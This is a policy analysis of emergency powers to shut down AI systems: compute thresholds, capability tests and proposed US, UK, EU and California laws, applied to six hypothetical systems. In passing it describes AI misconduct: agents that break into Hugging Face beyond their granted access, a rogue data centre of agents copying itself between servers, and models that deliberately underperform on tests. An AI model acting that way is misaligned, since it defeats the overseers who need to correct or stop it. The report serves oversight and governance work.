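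For these cases he recommends circuit breakers, automatic interventions that engineers set up in advance and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, grid equipment disconnects when the frequency goes out of range, and nuclear reactors shut down when safety readings exceed their limits. Barnett and colleagues also want such fail-safes in markets, power grids and supply chains. A circuit breaker responds to the price or the frequency, so it can work before anyone knows which software is responsible.

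Similarly, within a single plant, a pressure-relief valve and a hard-wired limit on pump speed protect a water main from a bad command, whether it came from System F, a software fault or a tired engineer. These safeguards give the utility less reason to switch off System B while it investigates.

Gruetzemacher considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for triggering the widest shutdowns because they can do harm when they trip by mistake. He also says that a breaker should disconnect by default if someone has compromised it. That is sensible for a waterworks' internet connection but would be dangerous for the power line to the pumps, where the safe default is to keep the water moving.

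## Can general and narrow AI be told apart by technical measures?

An order that stops some AI systems and spares others has to describe them in terms an engineer can check. "General-purpose" is hard to apply quickly, so researchers have looked for properties they can measure. Candidates include how much computing went into training a model, how varied its training data and tasks were, how well it scores on tests, and how freely it acts through tools. Most proposals start with the amount of computing because it is a single number and differs vastly between large and small models.

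### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication. For a network that learns from sequences, such as text, engineers commonly use this rule of thumb:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*C* is the training compute, and *N* is the number of parameters, which for practical purposes are the model's weights. *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on. A token is a short piece of text in a language model, one letter of DNA in a genome model, or one time step in a forecaster. When the network processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Running a finished model skips the adjustment,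 so inference takes only about 2 × *N* operations per token. Some large models use only part of their network for each token, and *N* then counts only the active parameters.

A demand forecaster with a million parameters might train on five years of hourly records, or about 44,000 hours. If a training example starts at every hour and covers a week (168 hours), one pass through the records contains about 7.4 million tokens. Fifty passes make 370 million, and the formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A different design could easily need five times as much, so 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ is a reasonable range. As a check, the most accurate of the German forecasters described earlier trained in about twelve minutes on one chip. In that time, even an Nvidia H100, a chip made for AI data centres, can perform only about 7 × 10¹⁷ half-precision operations, and a small model leaves much of such a chip idle.

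The formula doesn't suit every model. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, has only about 37 million parameters, but it applies them across a grid of about a million points, so it has no obvious token count. The training hardware gives a better estimate of its compute. GraphCast trained for about four weeks on 32 chips, each capable of up to 275 trillion operations a second. If they ran at half that speed on average, training took about 10²² FLOP.

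| Model | What it does | Basis of the estimate | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small demand forecaster | Predicts electricity demand | 1 million parameters, 370 million tokens | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| GraphCast | Predicts weather | 32 chips for four weeks | 10²² |
| Qwen3-4B | Small open-weight language model | 4 billion parameters, 36 trillion tokens | 9 × 10²³ |
| Evo 2 | Models and designs genomes | 40 billion parameters, 9.3 trillion tokens | 2 × 10²⁴ |
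| Grok 4 | Frontier language model of 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known. It took about 250 billion times as much computation as the small forecaster's. No plausible error in either estimate could account for a difference that large.

Compute is much less useful for telling apart the systems in the middle of the table. Evo 2, a genome model that resembles System C, used about two and a half times as much compute as Qwen3-4B, a chatbot that could be System D. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would restrict Evo 2 and permit Qwen3-4B. Officials might want to restrict Evo 2 anyway, given the danger of biological models, but a smaller biological model could be just as dangerous and fall below the threshold.

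### Who can supply the figure in an emergency

A developer knows a model's training compute from its own records, and a cloud company can estimate it from the number of chips a customer rented and for how long. Outsiders often have to guess. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers a language model's compute from its benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. By mid-2025 it had identified 33 models that probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but could not rule out. An error of that size matters little in forecasting but could put a model near the threshold on the wrong side of it.

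If officials have a register of large models, they can look up the figure in minutes. A file of weights found on a server is harder to classify, because the weights don't record how many tokens they were trained on. The size of the file still provides some evidence. At four bytes per parameter, the small forecaster takes up 4 megabytes. At two bytes, Qwen3-4B takes up 8 gigabytes and Evo 2 takes up 80 gigabytes. A file of a few megabytes almost certainly isn't a capable language model, although it could be a small add-on that modifies one.

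### The thresholds in a draft international agreement

The most detailed proposal for a compute threshold comes from MIRI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its training code, give supervised access to all its data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site before starting. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval.

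Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by what they can do, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas the number of operations is fairly easy to define and measure. They set the upper threshold slightly below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. They thought models below the threshold would not be dangerous with the algorithms of the time, and they wanted to leave some margin for better algorithms.

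The lower threshold, 10²² FLOP, is related to the draft's hardware limit, which would let people keep up to 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach that threshold, so hobbyists would be unlikely to cross it by accident. The same chips would need about two years to reach the upper threshold, 10²⁴ FLOP, so crossing it in secret would be slow.

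For models that already exist, the draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many have public weights, so governments could not stop people from running them, but they could prevent large-scale changes to them. Companies could also keep running their existing services. The limit therefore suits a halt to AI development but gives an official little help in an emergency. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a model could cause catastrophic harm through inference, inference would need controls too, and that these would be more invasive.

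Narrow systems get no automatic exemption from the training limits. The treaty's technical body could authorise exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and could let these projects exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. The United States or China could veto an exception. The draft also permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. A grid operator could retrain its forecasting models without reporting it, GraphCast's developers would be right at the reporting threshold, and Evo 2's developers would need an exception.

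### Why a fixed line ages

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, as training methods improve, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that once needed about 8 × 10²⁵. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the Transformer design alone cut the requirement by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on training methods as well, because a compute limit alone would gradually stop working.

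According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed compute threshold that once identified frontier models will therefore include many models that are no longer near the frontier, while models below the threshold become more capable.

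Training compute is already a poor guide to which model is stronger. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 covered the statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). By his account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models rank below Grok 4, released in 2025, in training compute.

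In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more, and guessed that one of them used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov also thought that better methods might since have cut the compute needed for a model of that level to about 10²⁶ FLOP. That would still be a hundred times the draft treaty's upper threshold, but if the requirement fell threefold each year, it would reach the threshold in a little over four years.

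Developers can also reach a given ability without a large training run of their own through distillation, in which they train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Suppose a model with 4 billion parameters is trained on a trillion tokens generated by a much larger model. By the formula, its training takes 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, about a fortieth of the draft treaty's upper limit. Generating those tokens is inference, so it doesn't count as training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes the result as a separation between the ability of the model in use and the original training run. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would still have to approve a run of this size and could examine its data.

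Retraining an existing model takes even less compute, typically less than 1% of the original training compute according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, 1% is 10²³ FLOP, which is the treaty's limit on further training, so most retraining of such a model would remain legal. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists two other methods from work by Pistillo and Villalobos: reusing components of existing models and expanding a trained model into a larger one.

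Using more compute at inference can improve a model's results without changing its weights or its training compute. The model can reason for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best. If it solves a problem on one attempt in ten, and someone can recognise a correct solution, then 50 independent attempts will produce one with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. Inference is also becoming cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, depending on the level.

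### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly want them used as an initial filter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using them to pick out models for closer scrutiny and some precautions, and leaves judgments about danger to other tests. The EU's AI Act uses its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold mainly in this way. The filter takes little effort to apply and spares the developers of small models from having to prove anything. It is also reasonably selective. Epoch AI's search for models above 10²⁵ FLOP found no biology, audio or game-playing models, though it did find three video generators, Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3.

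The researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rejects fixed thresholds more broadly. Hooker considers the link between compute and risk too uncertain and changeable, and calls hard-coded limits "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* would add inference compute to the measure. This would make the measure more complete, but a model's inference compute depends on how each user runs it and can change from hour to hour. *Beyond Training* accepts training compute as a useful pre-screen and notes that no existing threshold regime attaches any duty to inference.

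Hooker's objection is strong against using compute to decide which systems to stop, but much weaker against using a very low compute threshold to exempt systems. Suppose an order exempts every model trained with less than 10¹⁸ FLOP. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, it will take about 17 years before 10¹⁸ FLOP can do what 10²⁶ does now. Even if training became ten times as efficient each year, it would take eight years, and a regulator could lower the threshold in the meantime.

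An exemption for models below a low threshold of training compute would cover most small forecasters and pump controllers. The total would have to include the compute used to train any model they were built from, or somebody could retrain a frontier model for a few minutes and present it as a tiny one. The exemption would not cover larger narrow systems such as GraphCast, so officials would need another way to recognise those.

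### Breadth of training data and tasks

GraphCast was trained only on weather records, while Qwen3-4B was trained on text in many languages and on most subjects. This difference in breadth is close to what people mean by "narrow" and "general", but breadth has no standard unit. A count of tasks depends on how one divides them, so forecasting demand in twelve regions could count as one task or twelve.

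The developer is best placed to describe the training data, and under the draft treaty inspectors would see all of it for any run above 10²² FLOP. An outsider who has only the weights can't reconstruct the data, but an engineer on site can examine the system's inputs and outputs in minutes. A system such as the German forecasters, which outputs only a fixed row of numbers, can't write a program or an email.

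Systems A and B are easy to classify by breadth, but System C is not, because Evo 2 works with one kind of data and has many uses. The forecasting model Chronos-2 works with broad data but does only one type of task. An official who looked only at data would call Evo 2 narrow and Chronos-2 general, and those labels have little to do with how dangerous either model is.

A product's purpose can also be misleading. The maker of System E could truthfully call it a tool for summarising grid alarms, even though each answer comes from a frontier model. Retraining a language model on maintenance reports doesn't reliably remove its other abilities. The engineer therefore has to ask what the product is for and which model it was built on.

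### Tested capabilities

A capability test measures what a model can do, regardless of how it gained the ability. It can be a set of questions in one subject or a long practical task. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. This is convenient for ranking general models, but an official worried about cyberattacks would want the results of cyber tests.

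Scher and colleagues decided against a capability threshold because nobody can test a model before it exists. In an emergency, the models are already running and can be tested, but time is short. A thorough evaluation usually takes specialists days or weeks, and they need access to the model. Testing System F would also mean leaving it on, or restarting it somewhere isolated, while responders were trying to stop it. Responders would therefore need results that developers and outside evaluators had already produced. The draft treaty provides for such reviews of newly trained models, though it would use them to adjust its compute thresholds.

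A poor score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. Scher and colleagues point out that new prompting methods could make an old model perform much better on a critical test, and that a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly. Forecasting models and pump controllers are easier to assess because they can't even be given a programming question. Evo 2 can't answer one either, so a general benchmark would wrongly clear it, and it needs tests designed for biology.

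Unlike a compute line, a capability line keeps its meaning when training methods improve. If the line is the ability to break into a well-defended network, a model that can do so is over it, whether it took 10²⁶ or 10²³ FLOP to train. But the number of models over the line grows. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capability by six to seven months. If that lag holds, an ability available today only through a few companies' servers will be found in downloadable models about half a year later, and the line will then cover copies that no official can locate.

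In late 2026 developers began to discuss a measure that comes between compute and capability tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set shared limits using perplexity, which indicates how well a language model predicts text after the first stage of its training. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*)

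A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. A lower number is better. A METR employee, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it an improvement on compute alone because much recent progress seems to come from efficiency. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

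In reply, Anthropic's chief scientist published the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The paper notes that perplexity doesn't depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly as agents. Perplexity on text is also meaningless for a demand-forecasting model, and a genome model's perplexity on DNA can't be compared with a chatbot's on English. Perplexity can't separate narrow systems from general ones, though it could help developers decide when to slow down.

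### Autonomy and access to tools

Two models with equal scores can pose very different risks if one only answers questions and the other can run code and spend money. Officials need to know how long a model can work alone and what its operator has allowed it to do.

METR measures how long a task a model can complete. It times human experts on a range of tasks and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least" 16 hours, near the upper limit of what its tasks could measure. Evaluators can't easily tell apart models beyond that limit, but this matters less for an emergency order than for research, because any model near the limit can already carry out long plans.

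The company that runs a system configures its permissions, so it can list them fairly quickly. But the list shows only the access that the company granted. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they gained access that no one had meant to give them, and an accurate list of their permissions would not have included it.

Permissions can also change much faster than the model. The owner of System D can connect it to tools in an afternoon, without further training and without having to tell anyone, so a correct classification could become wrong within a day.

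Autonomy alone would be a bad reason to stop a system. System B, the waterworks' controller, sets pump speeds for weeks without human approval, which makes it more autonomous than most chatbots. An order against every AI that acts without such approval would stop System B but leave the assistant, System E, running, because a person carries out its suggestions.

### What the measures give for the six systems

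| System | Training compute | Data and tasks | General capability tests | Action through tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, demand forecaster | Far below 10²² FLOP | Narrow | Can't take them | None |
| B, pump controller | Far below 10²² FLOP | Narrow | Can't take them | One fixed control, unattended |
| C, genetic design model | About 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, if like Evo 2 | One kind of data, many tasks | Can't take them, needs biology tests | None |
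| D, downloaded language model | About 9 × 10²³ FLOP, if like Qwen3-4B | Broad | Well below the frontier | Whatever its owner connects |
| E, control-room assistant | Probably 10²⁵ FLOP or more | Broad model, narrow product | At or near the frontier | None, it advises people |
| F, data centre of agents | Probably 10²⁵ FLOP or more | Broad | At or near the frontier | Extensive |

An order based only on a compute threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop C, E and F. An order based only on whether a system acts unattended would stop B and F, and also D if its owner had connected it to tools. An order that required both strong general capability and action through tools would stop only F, the system most like those in the emergencies planners have in mind.

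That combination still has gaps. It does not flag System E, which may run on the very model that has gone wrong, so the order would also have to name the model and cover every product that uses it. It does not flag System C either, so controls on biological tools would have to deal with any danger that system poses. System D is the most difficult case because a small model may fail the general tests and still do serious damage with good tools and enough attempts. Only its owner can say what it is connected to.

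## Which AI could governments order shut down under current and proposed emergency powers?

Officials can order an AI system shut down only if they have legal authority over it, and most powers written with AI in mind are still proposals. The broadest would cover almost any program that makes predictions, while the narrowest would cover only models that took well over $100 million worth of computing to train, which may exclude some of the strongest models of 2026.

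### Definitions that cover almost any AI

US federal law has a general definition of artificial intelligence in 15 U.S.C. 9401, from a 2020 act on federal AI research. It covers a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A demand forecaster makes predictions, and a pump controller makes decisions that influence a real environment, so Systems A and B both fit, as do the other four example systems. Such a wide definition does little harm in a law about research funding, but a shutdown order that used it would stop the waterworks.

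A change in terminology has made such an order harder to interpret. On 29 September 2026 the Trump administration adopted "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, although almost everywhere else "superintelligence" means AI far more capable than people. An executive order told federal agencies to use the term but left the legal definition unchanged (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) already refers to a White House "SI Force".

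If a federal agency ordered utilities to stop "all Super Intelligence systems", a waterworks engineer would reasonably conclude that the order didn't cover the pumps, while a government lawyer could conclude that it did. The engineer would probably be closer to what the agency wanted, but an order shouldn't leave people guessing. It can cite the statutory definition it relies on and, better still, name the models.

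The broadest proposed shutdown power is in the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, tabled by Labour MP Alex Sobel. It would let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems that a data centre uses or deploys. It defines an AI system as one that can infer from its input how to generate "predictions, digital content, recommendations, decisions or other similar outputs", or how to influence a physical or virtual environment. The amendment has no compute threshold and no test of generality.

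It also limits the power to AI systems that a data centre makes available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom, or to providers and operators of essential services. There must also be an emergency, in which an AI system in a data centre has caused or contributed to a compromise of important network and information systems, resulting in a catastrophic risk. Large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure counts as catastrophic, as does severe, large-scale harm to human life.

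However, the wording does not limit the shutdown to the AI that caused the emergency. Once an emergency exists, the Secretary of State could stop any AI system that meets the availability test. System A, the demand forecaster on a rented cloud server, meets that test because an essential service relies on it. The regulations could be narrower than the amendment allows, and a court might well require a minister to act proportionately. But under the current text, a grid operator would have to assume that its forecasting system could be shut down.

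Eleven other MPs signed the amendment, from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, along with an independent. The House of Commons had not considered it as of 3 June 2026, and a backbench amendment rarely becomes law without the government's support.

Both countries also have emergency laws that are older than modern AI. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets British ministers make temporary regulations that prohibit specified activities when, for example, an event threatens supplies of energy or water. The Communications Act of 1934 lets a US president who has proclaimed a state or threat of war close facilities for wire communication, though it is debatable whether a data centre is one. Neither law defines AI, so whoever drafted an order under either would have to write a definition during the emergency, and might accidentally include the machine learning that controls water pumps.

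### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a much narrower bill in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It concerns developers of the most powerful AI systems, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

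The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* selects its targets mainly by computing cost and company earnings. It covers systems that meet the general definition of artificial intelligence in 15 U.S.C. 9401 and whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing in the United States. The Secretary of Homeland Security determines that price. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' earnings.

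Besides developers, the bill covers a company that "operates a system that incorporates such technology", but only if the company also makes the technology available to third parties and passes the revenue test. A grid operator with System E, the control-room assistant, does neither, so it is not covered. The phrase is more likely to matter for a large software or cloud company that sells products built on somebody else's model. Such a company could receive an order even if it had never trained a model.

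An order to the company that hosts the frontier model could still shut down System E, because the assistant would stop working when the model did. The order's only protection for the grid operator is a requirement that the host notify users "to the extent practicable".

The bill would not cover some dangerous models. It exempts anyone who operates or supplies a model solely for personal, academic or non-commercial use, so a research group that gave away a very large model could be exempt. Someone who downloads such a model and runs it at home is exempt too. The original developer might be a covered company, but an order to "stop inference" can't make it stop copies it doesn't control.

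The Secretary would have to update the definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, taking into account what the models can do, including their chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and how developers release the weights. A future Secretary could try to include a much cheaper biological model, but the revenue test would also have to change, since few if any such tools earn $500 million a year.

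### What $100 million means in FLOP

The bill's threshold is in dollars and most others are in operations, so comparing them requires an assumed price and speed. Suppose that renting one AI chip costs $2.50 an hour, and that the chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is about 40% of an Nvidia H100's rated speed. Then:

- $100 million ÷ $2.50 = 40 million chip-hours
- 40 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds = 1.44 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds
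- 1.44 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At that rate, a dollar buys nearly 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. Training the small demand forecaster from the previous section would cost less than a cent, GraphCast about $17,000, and a genome model like Evo 2 about $4 million. All three are so far below the $100 million threshold that no dispute over prices could put them above it.

For frontier models, the threshold depends heavily on the hourly price. It is about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at $5 an hour and almost 10²⁶ at $1.50. A company near the threshold could not be sure whether it was over until the Secretary set a price. It would also need to know what to count, because the bill refers to computing power used to develop a system, which could include failed runs, experiments and the generation of training data. If these count, a model whose final training run cost $60 million might exceed the threshold.

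Over time, more capable models would also fall below the $100 million threshold. If the price of an operation fell by 30% a year, $100 million would buy about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP after four years. Training methods would also have improved. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite for their draft treaty, a model trained with that much compute would match one that needs about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP with present methods, roughly 40 times the estimate for Grok 4. A company could develop such a model without coming under the bill unless the Secretary lowered the limit in one of the annual updates.

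### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by Republican Jay Obernolte in July 2026, defines a "frontier model" by both its generality and its training compute. The model must be a "foundation model", which the bill defines as one trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Its training must also have taken more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

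The July text misprints the threshold as "10✖26", which is 260. *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, a commentary on the bill, takes it to mean 10²⁶. If a court applied the number literally, every chatbot in the country would be a frontier model, including System D, but the generality test would still exempt the pump controller and the demand forecaster because their output is not general.

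With the correct number, the generality test changes little for now, because no known narrow model has used close to 10²⁶ operations. It would matter if somebody built a weather model that large. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has no such test. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it defines an advanced AI system by training compute alone, also with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It would therefore treat a weather model and a chatbot trained with the same amount of compute alike.

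The more immediate problem with the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is that it misses some general models. At the prices assumed above, that much compute costs about $170 million, so the threshold is noticeably higher than the Kill Switch bill's. Sam McCandlish says most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If McCandlish counted compute the way the FRONTIER Act does, the Secretary of Commerce could not use the act to stop those models, however dangerous they turned out to be.

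Regulators could not fix this themselves, because the July text lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute threshold but not lower it. This is probably the bill's most serious defect as an emergency power, since better training methods are producing stronger models with less compute. The restriction would make more sense if the main worry were ordinary models growing past the threshold. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is also inflexible, because the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

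In other respects the July text covers more than competing proposals. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release. The power over internal use is important because System F may do all its work inside the company that built it. The order could also apply to only some users, purposes or channels of access.

An emergency order would automatically cover versions of the named model made by modifying its weights, for instance by retraining them, storing them at lower precision or merging them with another model's. It would also cover any model developed after the order that learned "in substantial part" from the named model's outputs. This is a reasonable precaution, given the evidence that models can pass on hidden traits through such data, but it could also cover a narrow system. If the grid operator retrained System A mostly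 on data that the named model had generated, the new forecaster would count as a derived model despite being tiny and having no generality, unless the retraining took place before the order.

The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. Someone with no ties to the developer who downloads and modifies the model does not clearly fall into any of these groups, so the order might cover that person's copy without requiring them to shut it down.

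The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting at most 45 days, then a final order lasting 90 days, which could be renewed on a new finding of danger. The warning might come from one of the independent organisations that would inspect the largest developers under the bill. According to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), these organisations must refer any imminent catastrophic risk they find to the Secretary within 72 hours.

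The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there. Trahan, the Democrat who led it with Obernolte, has since put forward a revised version without him. According to Hashim and colleagues, the new version leaves stronger state laws in force and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its definitions may differ from those in the July bill, so the threshold and the power to change it in only one direction need checking against the revised text.

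### Licences, halts and a ban

Two more proposals appeared in early December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy published the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft and have not yet formally introduced it.

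A licence mainly keeps a dangerous model off the market, and helps less once the model is running in thousands of businesses. The SAFE draft comes closer to an emergency power. Hashim and colleagues, who consider it the strongest of the new bills, write that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, although most of the draft's other measures would take 18 months to begin. Officials could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, though that power fits a halt better than an emergency shutdown.

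Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to prohibit the most capable systems. The definition in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", AI that someone could easily modify to do so, and systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. It uses no compute figure. Developers would have to pause work on "advanced AI" until a new federal agency had rules in place.

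Like other capability tests, this definition still applies as training methods improve. It also clearly excludes narrow systems, since a model that predicts demand better than any human can't do other tasks. It is less clear which general systems it covers. Frontier models of late 2026 outperform most people at programming, mathematics and translation, so the model behind Systems E and F might already qualify, depending on whether "human" means an average person or an expert and on how many tasks make a broad range. An official who relied on the definition in an emergency would risk a lawsuit. Evaluators also can't safely test directly whether a system could overthrow humanity.

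The Sanders–Casar bill also differs from the others in what happens to a model after a shutdown. The new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, whereas a company under a Kill Switch order would have to preserve the model's weights. Preserving the weights lets investigators find out what went wrong and lets the company restore a service that people need, but a thief could steal them or an official could mistakenly restart the model.

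The Sanders–Casar bill and the administration use similar terms differently. The bill's "Artificial Superintelligence" covers a few systems at most, whereas "Super Intelligence" in a federal agency's letter could mean the program that sets the speed of a pump.

### California

In 2024, California nearly enacted Senate Bill 1047, a frontier AI bill that applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The two House bills now use these thresholds separately. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release or use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them, according to *SB53 APCP analysis* (2025), which covers the bill that followed it.

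Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The biological design tools discussed earlier are the best evidence for that view, but they are a weaker argument against a size threshold in a shutdown power, because a shutdown does little to prevent their misuse.

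The state's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it gives no official the power to shut down a model. On 7 December 2026 State Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that would go further. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the bill would let the Governor's Office of Emergency Services slow development with a cap on the compute that large frontier developers may use to build more capable systems. The cap would restrain work on future models but do little about one already running.

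### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act rules on general-purpose models, and it can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model must have "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. As a rough test, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text. That compute threshold is a thousandth of the FRONTIER Act's.

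Under the guidelines, a model can pass the test and still not count as general-purpose. One example is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP solely to transcribe speech. It is large enough and produces text, but the Commission would not count it because it does only a narrow set of tasks. A weather model of the same size is also outside the category. The guidelines thus offer a way to exempt large narrow systems such as GraphCast.

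But the Commission's power is a tool for regulating a market. A recall works on a company that has put a product on sale and wants to keep doing business in Europe. The Act gives the Commission time to request documents, evaluate the model and discuss remedies with its provider. None of these steps suits an AI that is copying itself between servers.

### How the definitions treat the six systems

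The table shows which of the six example systems each definition covers. Even if a system is covered, officials could act only in the kind of emergency the power applies to.

| System | General US definition of AI | UK amendment NC12 | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, demand forecaster | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| B, pump controller | Yes | No | No | No | No |
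| C, genetic design model | Yes | Only if hosted for many UK users or an essential service | No | No | Probably not |
| D, downloaded language model | Yes | No | No | Only if derived from a model named in an order | The model yes, but a recall may not reach this copy |
| E, control-room assistant | Yes | Yes, if a UK data centre hosts it | If the model took over $100 million of compute | If the model took over 10²⁶ operations | Yes, through the model's provider |
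| F, data centre of agents | Yes | Only if enough outsiders or an essential service can use it | If over $100 million and the company passes the revenue test | If over 10²⁶ operations, including internal use | If the model is on the EU market |

Systems A and B are both small, narrow and harmless by themselves, but the British amendment covers only A, because A runs in a data centre and B runs on the water utility's own hardware. If the utility moved its pump software to the cloud, the amendment would cover it too, even though the software would be no more dangerous.

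The entry for System F under NC12 is stranger because an AI system counts as "used or deployed" only if a data centre makes it available to many people in the UK or to essential services. The definition of an emergency uses the same phrase. If F's agents worked only for their developer, even an attack by those agents on the national grid would not count as an emergency, and the Secretary of State could not use this power to shut the data centre. Sobel and the other signatories are very unlikely to have wanted this result, since the amendment also requires regular reports to Parliament on AI that could escape human oversight. Extending the definition of "used or deployed" to systems that a developer uses internally would close the gap.

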